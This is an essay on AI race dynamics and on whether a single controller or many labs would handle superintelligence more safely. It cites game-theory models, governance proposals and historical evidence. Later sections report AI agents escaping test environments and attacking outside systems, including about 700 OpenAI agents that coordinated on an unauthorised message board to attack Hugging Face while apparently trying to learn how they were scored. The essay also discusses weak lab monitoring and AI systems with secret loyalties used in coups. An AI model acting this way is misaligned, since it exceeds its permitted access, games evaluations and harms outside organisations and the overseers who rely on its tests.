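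The model gives some support to people who want a careful lab to take a big lead, because in the model a leader that is further ahead takes more care. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to complete safety. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 produces an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 produces a 40% risk.

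But a lab that plans to shut down all the others gives them a reason to fear its success, as Critch warned. In the model, that fear counts as greater enmity. If enmity between two teams that knew each other's capabilities rose from 0.5 to 1, the average risk would rise from 42% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. These steps can reduce the number of competitors without making any of them fear the winner.

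### When a lead makes the laggard desperate

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's safety matters, and the most capable team wins when everyone's capabilities are known. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, a weaker competitor can win by taking risks, so the model can show how the leader's caution affects the state behind it.

The next table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which small differences in capability matter a lot. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and one that pauses has none.

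| | Evenly matched states | A leader that would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe costs as much as a safe win is worth** | Both race: 15% risk | Leader pauses, laggard races: 5% risk |
| **Catastrophe costs three times as much** | Both pause if they trust each other: no risk. Both race if they don't: 15% | Leader pauses, laggard races: 5% risk |

The 5% comes from the laggard, which has a 33% chance of overtaking the paused leader and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it does. So a large lead reduces the danger when neither state is very worried about catastrophe. But it can increase the danger when both are worried enough to pause together, because the laggard has little chance of winning unless it takes the risk.

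People in a simplified race also seem to respond strongly to their position in it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and paid more immediately, but built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference between these groups, or a role for people's general attitudes to risk. The paper points instead to early momentum, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind. Participants risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment can't show how a lab would treat a danger to everyone.

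The models disagree about whether rivals should know each other's progress. *Racing to the precipice* finds that information usually makes the race more dangerous, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research. They examine a strategy in which the firm behind always races to catch up, while the leader may stop at some distance ahead of safety research until either its rival or the research catches up.

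Suppose racing makes both firms' profits grow by 20% a year, and keeping pace with safety makes them grow by 10%. If the firms face a constant risk of more than 10% a year once they pass the safety threshold, both do better by keeping pace with safety. Either firm could still gain by pulling ahead alone, because it would also take profits from its rival. If the rival can't detect this for months, the firm has time to build a large lead.

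The models reach different conclusions mainly because the teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their safety level only once. They can use what they know about a rival's strength to decide how much risk to take, but they can't respond to one another's moves. Real labs can, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic on this point. Their result also counts against a lab trying to gain the controlling role through secrecy.

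### The Manhattan trap

Governments may have more violent ways to respond to a rival's progress. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence. The first is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

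China would have a strong reason to attack an American project that could cancel out its nuclear weapons. It might try cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger only if China didn't recognise the threat, didn't know how close the project was, or expected to win the race. If China didn't recognise the threat, the United States would have little reason to race. The project would be hard to hide because it would need huge amounts of electricity, many chips and well-known researchers. And if China expected to win, the race would be too close to leave much time for safety.

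The American lead may also disappear if China can steal the model weights, but China has more reason to attack if it can't steal them.

Even a project that avoided war could lose control of its AI, because a system able to defeat every army could also defeat its makers. A lead is most likely to be decisive if progress is too fast for other states to respond, but that speed also leaves little time to develop better ways of controlling the AI. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to defend.

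They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to be more than 50% confident. If it were worth more than 10, the race would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

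The argument depends mainly on how good it would be to win, so someone who thinks a lone winner could stay safe and democratic will not find the payoff of 2 convincing. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state might rationally race. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers equally bad. A purely self-interested United States would go ahead. Inspections that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse that choice, even if the United States remained purely self-interested.

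### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They think no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival's project threatens its survival whether the rival loses control of the AI or uses it as a weapon. They expect states to disable a threatening project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

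If MAIM worked, nobody could gain sole control of advanced AI, because every major power could stop the others. A state that knew its project would be sabotaged would have less reason to start it. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also warn that a US "Superintelligence Manhattan Project" would typically lead to extreme escalation.

Critics doubt that sabotage would be effective or safe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. But they add that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other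 side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Deciding when to sabotage a rival's project would be very difficult. Suppose a state regards nuclear war and permanent domination as equally bad. If sabotage carries a 5% risk of nuclear war, it makes sense only if it lowers the chance of domination by more than five percentage points. A government that thinks superintelligence is a fantasy would wait too long, and a frightened one might attack a harmless project. Nobody can measure AI capabilities as reliably as inspectors can count missiles, so the two sides could easily disagree about who was ahead.

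In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat deterrence as a promising alternative to racing, but they expect it to slow AI down, not stop it permanently. They also fear military escalation, because if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike.

A foreign government that feared an American superintelligence would have much the same reason to sabotage a private lab's data centre as a national project's. The lab would need its own government's protection, and the government would probably ask for some control in return.

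### Shared limits

If nobody can safely win the race, the competitors could agree to slow it. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* estimates how much this might reduce the risk. Each lab gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the extra danger it creates for everyone. In the paper's main scenario, three labs race through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they could devote to research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety would cut the risk only to 53.6%.

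Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumes that safety knowledge builds up steadily over time, so these figures are not forecasts. If researchers learned little from the extra time, slowing down would achieve far less. But the comparison shows why spending more on safety is a poor substitute for slowing the race, at least if safety research needs time as well as computers.

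One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it paused training for the second time in three months after its agents escaped a secure test environment (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

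Many people inside the labs already wanted a way to slow down together. Their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In September, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

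On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

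OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is eight, and a better model scores lower. The score is easy to compute, but it may miss dangerous improvements, because a model could become much more capable with better tools or more time to work on each problem without predicting text any better.

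Constantin noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The July letter also leaves these questions open. The White House Accord provides for audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the earlier example of two labs tempted to cut safety, the fine worked because an enforcer could catch offenders and make them pay. OpenAI has suggested what to measure, and the Accord would bring in auditors, but nobody has yet agreed on a penalty.

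The labs would also have to agree on who sets the limits. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect established companies. If today's leaders chose the thresholds, they might choose ones that suited their own models and kept newcomers out. Limits that applied only to American labs would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up. Without a penalty, a lab that secretly passed a threshold would risk little more than its reputation and could gain the lead that everyone else had agreed to give up.

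## Who makes worse mistakes, one decision-maker or many

A lab may exceed an agreed limit because its leaders sincerely but wrongly believe that their new model is safe. A sole controller could make the same mistake, and nobody could overrule it. The choice between one controller and many developers therefore depends partly on which arrangement leads to fewer bad decisions, and on how bad the worst ones are.

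### One approval or two

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) analyses how an organisation's structure affects its mistakes. In its model, reviewers accept or reject projects and sometimes misjudge them. In a *hierarchy*, a second reviewer checks every project the first approves, so a project needs both approvals to go ahead. In a *polyarchy*, the reviewers act independently, and a project that one rejects can go to the other, so it needs only one approval.

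Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If both must approve, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects go ahead, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. If one approval is enough, a project is blocked only when both reject it, so 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of good projects go ahead, along with 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% of bad ones. The table also gives the average result per proposal when half of all proposals are good.

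| | One reviewer | Both must approve | Either can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good projects that go ahead** | 80% | 64% | 96% |
| **Bad projects that go ahead** | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| **Average result if a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 1** | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| **Average result if a good project gains 3 and a bad one loses 1** | 1.10 | 0.94 | 1.26 |
| **Average result if a good project gains 1 and a bad one loses 10** | −0.60 | 0.12 | −1.32 |

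The two rules give different results only when the reviewers disagree. Here they disagree about 32% of good projects and 32% of bad ones, so a disputed project is equally likely to be good or bad. It is worth going ahead only if a success would gain more than a failure would lose, so a disputed project should wait when its failure could kill everyone.

"One project" can mean very different arrangements. If one executive decides alone, 20% of bad launches go ahead. If the chief executive, the safety team and an outside board each have a veto and judge independently, fewer than 1% do, but the vetoes also block about half of the good launches. Five labs that can each launch without permission resemble a polyarchy. If all five consider the same bad launch, there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, which is the unilateralist's curse with less careful developers.

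A single project with working vetoes could therefore be much safer than several unregulated labs, but the added safety would come from the vetoes. A law requiring two independent inspectors to approve every launch would protect the public just as well with five labs, provided that once the inspectors rejected a design, no lab could launch it.

Independent decisions are less dangerous when each one affects only the people it covers. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide while dozens of other countries allowed its sale. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, but her refusal spared most American families. Her caution would have achieved nothing if one country's approval had exposed the whole world, as one lab's launch of a dangerous superintelligence would.

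Central control can also suppress a good idea everywhere at once. In 1948, with Stalin's approval, the Soviet agricultural academy endorsed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics, and Soviet biologists could not freely teach or study the subject until the 1960s. Geneticists in other countries continued their work, but a singleton with Lysenko's views would have left no independent country where they could do so.

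Sah and Stiglitz find that reviewers in a hierarchy become less strict because they know that somebody else is checking. If two reviewers each relax enough to approve 35% of bad projects, 12% get past both, three times as many as before. A project's internal vetoes may therefore give less protection than you would expect from their number.

In a polyarchy, reviewers become stricter, because nobody will recheck their approvals and some of the projects they see have already failed elsewhere. In one version of the model, with equal gains and losses, this strictness makes the polyarchy more profitable when most proposals are bad. But each firm in the model bears the full loss from its own failures. An AI lab that would bear only part of the harm from a global catastrophe has less reason to be so strict.

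### Majorities and shared mistakes

A committee can avoid some of the drawbacks of both rules. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) examines how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when each extra evaluation has a cost. With five of the reviewers described above, a majority vote approves 94% of good projects and 6% of bad ones, both better than a single reviewer's rates.

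The French mathematician Condorcet explained in 1785 why majorities can do well. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between a right and a wrong answer, that each is right more than half the time, and that their mistakes are independent. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If voters are right less than half the time, a bigger group does worse. With 101 voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

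The theorem also fails when voters make the same mistakes. In the last column below, misleading evidence fools everyone 20% of the time, and the rest of the time each voter has a 75% chance of being right. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, as in the middle column.

| Voters | Majority is right if mistakes are independent | Majority is right if some mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|
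| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 11 | 75% | 77% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

A group with these shared mistakes can't do better than 80%, however many voters join. A controller who consults a hundred copies of one AI model has the same problem, because the copies have the same training and will tend to make the same errors. A controller could do better by consulting people and AI systems with different training and evidence, but would have to welcome their disagreement and listen to it.

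### Leaders and economic growth

Theory predicts that concentrating decisions makes results more variable. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralised system. A capable person at the top appoints good managers throughout the system, and an incapable one can fill it with bad managers.

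*Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) tests whether national leaders affect economic growth. Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth after an ordinary change of leader is weak evidence that the leader caused it. Jones and Olken therefore compared growth before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents since the Second World War. Growth tended to change sharply, for better or worse, when an autocrat died, but they found no such effect for democratic leaders. They estimate that a leader who is better by one standard deviation raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which would make national income roughly 16% higher after a decade.

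This is good evidence that who is in charge matters more when few people can restrain them. The study measures only how much growth changes, so it doesn't show whether autocrats do worse on average. Fifty-seven deaths are also a small sample to divide by type of government, and an autocrat's death may change the whole regime as well as the leader. William Easterly and Steven Pennings add, in *Shrinking Dictators* (2018), that growth during a leader's term is a poor guide to the leader's contribution, because so much of that growth is noise.

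Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira found in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* (2002) that growth rates varied more among less democratic countries, which included some of the best and worst performers. Concentrated power probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because poor countries and oil exporters are more likely to be autocracies and are also more exposed to price shocks.

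A wide spread of possible outcomes is more dangerous for a singleton than for one country among many. Suppose an autocracy has an equal chance of growing by 6% a year, growing by 2% or shrinking by 2%. A hundred autocracies would grow by about 2% on average, and the failures could learn from the successes. A single world autocracy would get only one of the three results, and if it got the worst, world income would fall by 45% in 30 years.

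Democracies also seem to do better on average. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues compared 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, which can distort simple comparisons, so the study adjusted for each country's income in the preceding years. It found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% in the long run, or about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year if spread over 25 years. The researchers got similar results when they used waves of democratisation in the surrounding region to predict which countries would change.

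Better decisions are only one possible reason for this gain. The study suggests that new democracies also invest more, educate more children and suffer less unrest. The gain may also be larger than official statistics show. Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' reported growth with the brightness of their lights at night, seen from space, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%.

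### Famine and war

China's Great Famine of 1959 to 1961 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people in the countryside. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared found that villages kept too much food, on average, to explain such a severe famine. They also found that death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person, the opposite of the pattern in ordinary years.

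They trace this to how the government collected grain. It set quotas according to expected harvests, took a larger share from productive regions and could not adjust the quotas when harvests fell short. Suppose two regions each need 60 units of grain, and planners expect one to produce 100 and the other 200. They set quotas of 40 and 140, leaving 60 in each. If both harvests are 15% smaller than expected, the first region grows 85 and keeps 45. The second grows 170 and keeps only 30, so its people go hungrier even though they grew twice as much.

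Meng, Qian and Yared estimate that this policy explains roughly a third to two-fifths of the deaths. Even a well-meaning planner with slow information might have set rigid quotas. But people who could act on the disaster also had trouble getting news of it. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, and when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised Mao in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued his policies.

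The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that faces an election risks losing office if it ignores them. India has had no famine on China's scale since independence. Critics dispute whether a few food crises in democracies, such as the one in Bihar, India, in 1966 and 1967, should count against Sen's claim. The claim is about sudden, visible disasters, and democracies can tolerate slower ones for decades.

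Democracies may also choose their wars more carefully. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam studied wars between states from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93% of the wars they started, and dictatorships won 60%. Reiter and Stam argue that elected leaders avoid wars they would probably lose because they need public consent and fear losing office after a defeat. The public acts like the second reviewer in the earlier model.

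The 93% comes from only about 15 wars. In *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009), Alexander Downes reanalysed the data. He included draws and separated the states that started a war from those that joined later, and no longer found a reliable democratic advantage. A second reviewer helps little when both rely on the same bad information. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American and British intelligence agencies both wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and both countries' legislatures voted for war.

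### Where central decisions work better

The comparison of India and China also provides some of the best evidence for central control. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that, because India's ordinary death rate was higher than China's, India had as many extra deaths about every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. China's government had spread basic health care and food distribution much more widely than India's. The same centralised state that provided these routine services very well failed catastrophically to recognise its own mistake.

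Central authority can help provide other public goods. Nicola Gennaioli and Ilia Rainer (2007) found that African countries whose peoples had more centralised institutions before colonisation now tend to have better schooling, health care and roads. Gennaioli and Rainer suggest that central rulers made local chiefs more accountable. The study compares conditions more than a century apart, so other differences between these societies may explain part of the result.

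Too many vetoes can leave a government unable to act. From the mid-seventeenth century, any deputy in the Polish parliament could block its legislation and end the session. Only one session passed laws during the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided all of its territory among themselves. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, requiring five reviewers to agree would stop almost every bad project but also two-thirds of the good ones. A good project might be an urgent defence against somebody else's AI, and during an intelligence explosion a few months of argument could be too long.

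These examples support central authority for carrying out a policy already known to work, or for acting quickly in an emergency. They give much less support to letting one person decide whether an untested technology is safe. Buterin's emergency pause would combine quick action with checks, since any one of its three bodies could stop AI within a week but all three would have to agree to restart it.

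### From governments to labs

No world government has existed, and no company has controlled superintelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of national leaders, who face foreign rivals even when they have no opposition at home. A controller without rivals would probably have less to learn from, so these studies may understate the danger of its mistakes. But a controller that limited itself to preventing catastrophic AI would have fewer chances to ruin an economy than Mao did.

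AI advisers could fix some of the failures that led to the famine. A system reading satellite images and thousands of local reports might have noticed the poor harvest within days. It could also challenge a leader without fearing for its career. But the controller would choose how to train it, and an AI trained to please its user could be as useless as a frightened official and much more persuasive. If the same AI compiled the reports, checked them and advised on the response, one flaw could affect every stage.

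How familiar the question is also matters. Governments misjudged harvests and wars despite centuries of experience with them. A lab deciding whether its first superintelligence is safe would be judging something nobody had seen before, perhaps using tests that the system recognised as tests. Condorcet's theorem implies that giving the decision to a large group would not help if almost everyone had the wrong idea. Evidence of how well labs judge their existing systems would be a better guide.

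### How well labs judge their own systems

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

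The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A lab can therefore reach the right conclusion today for reasons that stop holding as its models improve. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

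METR had found similar weaknesses earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned the strength of the reasoning in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR expected Anthropic to revise both reports after these reviews. Outsiders found these gaps even though some of the best-informed people in the world had written the reports.

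Anthropic and METR also differed over how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording sounds much more certain than the private wording, although the numbers hardly differ.

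METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't check this. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR's and Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

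### When agents left their test environments

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI discovered that they had misjudged whether their agents could reach the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet.

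Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. The company discovered those transcripts only in August, while assembling material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic also misjudged what the incidents meant. It wrote to Congress that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". In its September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned after all, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

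The UK AI Security Institute, a government tester, had a similar problem when it challenged Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. When it later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall.

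OpenAI's failure was larger. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents were using an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and concludes that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

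OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring outside approval only before a public launch would not have stopped it. A sole controller's most dangerous systems would probably also be internal, so outside vetoes would have to cover training and testing as well as release.

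None of these incidents caused a catastrophe, and the public knows about them partly because the labs disclosed them. They also don't show that a single controller would do worse. Competition may have caused some of the mistakes, and an advocate could expect a lab without rivals to test more patiently. But competition can't explain all of them, because the UK institute had no product to sell and still left its test connected to the internet.

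The incidents also don't show that having many labs would be enough. The same outside partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases. If several labs hired that partner, each could make the same mistake while believing it had checked independently.

Outside reviewers seem to have helped more, even with limited access. Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing evidence for one of them. In October it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this as a way to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand. A sole controller could invite the same scrutiny, but if nobody could displace it, reviewers would have access only as long as it chose to let them in. Anthropic, by contrast, has customers, competitors and a government that may object if it sends reviewers away.

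## Whether a well-meaning controller would stay that way

A controller has a reason to correct an honest mistake, but may have no reason to stop abusing the role if the abuse gets them what they want. Abuse could come about in three ways. Ruthless people might be more likely to win the role, a controller who needs nobody's help might have no reason to treat people well, or power might change someone who began with good intentions. A reliable personality test could keep a sadist out, but it would not stop a decent person from becoming worse after ten years in power.

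### Who wins the role

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine the danger that a malevolent person gains power. They define malevolence as a mixture of psychopathy, narcissism, sadism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others), which they see in Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They worry most about malevolent people with enough self-control to hide it. Such a person can lie, betray allies and threaten rivals where more scrupulous competitors hold back. Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that people can't fake.

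Evidence from business suggests that ruthlessness gives a small advantage. *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) assessed 203 people whose companies had picked them for management training. Eight of them, about 4%, reached a common threshold for psychopathy, compared with roughly 1% of the general population, but eight is a very small number. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found only a weak link between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader.

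Even a small advantage in winning promotions can make malevolent people much more common at the top of a lab. Suppose 2% of a lab's recruits are malevolent, and a malevolent candidate is 1.5 times as likely as anyone else to win each promotion. After five promotions, 13% of the people still rising would be malevolent. Competition also rewards some good traits, since a lab's leader has to attract researchers who could work almost anywhere, and many of them prefer an honest employer.

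Seizing control also selects for leaders who have no moral objection to it, because those who think it wrong to take over the world will decline to do it. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that many of the ways power becomes concentrated have bad selection effects. This is a stronger objection to a lab that takes control by force than to a body whose members elect its director.

### Why rulers need other people

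*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and colleagues, 2003) explains good government mainly by what rulers need rather than by their character. Under its *selectorate theory*, a ruler stays in office by keeping the support of a "winning coalition", the people whose backing is essential. This may be a few generals in a dictatorship or millions of voters in a democracy. The ruler can reward the coalition privately, with money or jobs, or provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water.

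Suppose a ruler has 100 to spend, and a public health programme costing 100 would be worth 1 to every citizen. If the coalition has ten members, the ruler could give each of them 10 in cash, which would buy more support than the programme. If it has a thousand members, each would get only 0.1 in cash, so the programme would buy more support. Both a selfish ruler and a generous one would then have a reason to fund it.

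King Leopold II ruled two countries under very different conditions. In Belgium he depended on an elected parliament, and his reign brought wider voting rights and limits on child labour. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo personally, and he needed little more than an armed force to rule it. His agents killed people, took hostages and cut off hands to make villagers collect rubber. The same man ruled both countries, so his character alone can't explain the difference, although he may also have cared less about Africans than about Belgians.

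The wider evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argued that many of the book's statistical results disappear when the analysis properly accounts for democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues defended the theory with new tests. The size of a coalition is hard to separate from everything else that distinguishes democracies, such as courts and a free press.

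Even the harshest rulers have needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. If AI systems could fight, govern and produce everything a ruler wanted, the winning coalition might shrink to whoever instructed those systems. Selectorate theory implies that other people's lives would then depend on what the ruler happened to want, though it doesn't predict that the ruler would be cruel.

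### Whether power changes people

The experiments on power and character vary greatly in quality. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky, Joe Magee and colleagues asked 57 students to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a letter E on their forehead. A third of those who had recalled having power drew it so it looked backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. This suggested that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view. But *Many Labs 3* (2016), by Charles Ebersole and colleagues, retested one of that paper's experiments on roughly 3,000 people and found almost no effect.

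The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is much better known and even less reliable. It had only 24 participants, and Thibault Le Texier (2019) showed in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* that the organisers had coached the guards.

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports a stronger test. Some participants acted as leaders and divided real money between themselves and their followers. They could take more by choosing options that left the group with less overall. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders did this more often when they had more followers and when they had more options. In the second, with 240, honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power.

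Power may affect people differently depending on their values. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles, Scott DeRue and colleagues surveyed 173 working adults and ran an experiment with 102 students, who could each take up to ten points from a shared pool. Among students who had just recalled having power, those who cared least about being moral took about 7.5 points, compared with about 5.5 for those who cared most. This gives some support for choosing a controller carefully, but the experiment used the same kind of writing exercise as Galinsky and colleagues' study, so it needs a large replication too.

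Bendahan and colleagues' results are a good reason not to rely on a controller's honesty alone. These studies don't show the effects of decades of total power, because the participants had power only briefly and over small stakes.

### Insiders with loyal AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, such as the leaders of a frontier lab or a government, could use advanced AI to seize power. They identify three risk factors.

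AI could replace staff who might refuse to take part in a plot. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 13%. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to 90%.

An AI system might have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve its users or its country while really serving one person. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, they could pass such a loyalty on. A government that bought the system could then depend on AI that an insider controlled.

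The last is exclusive access. During an intelligence explosion, a few people inside a lab might have far better AI than anyone who could oppose them. Other institutions might not even know these systems existed.

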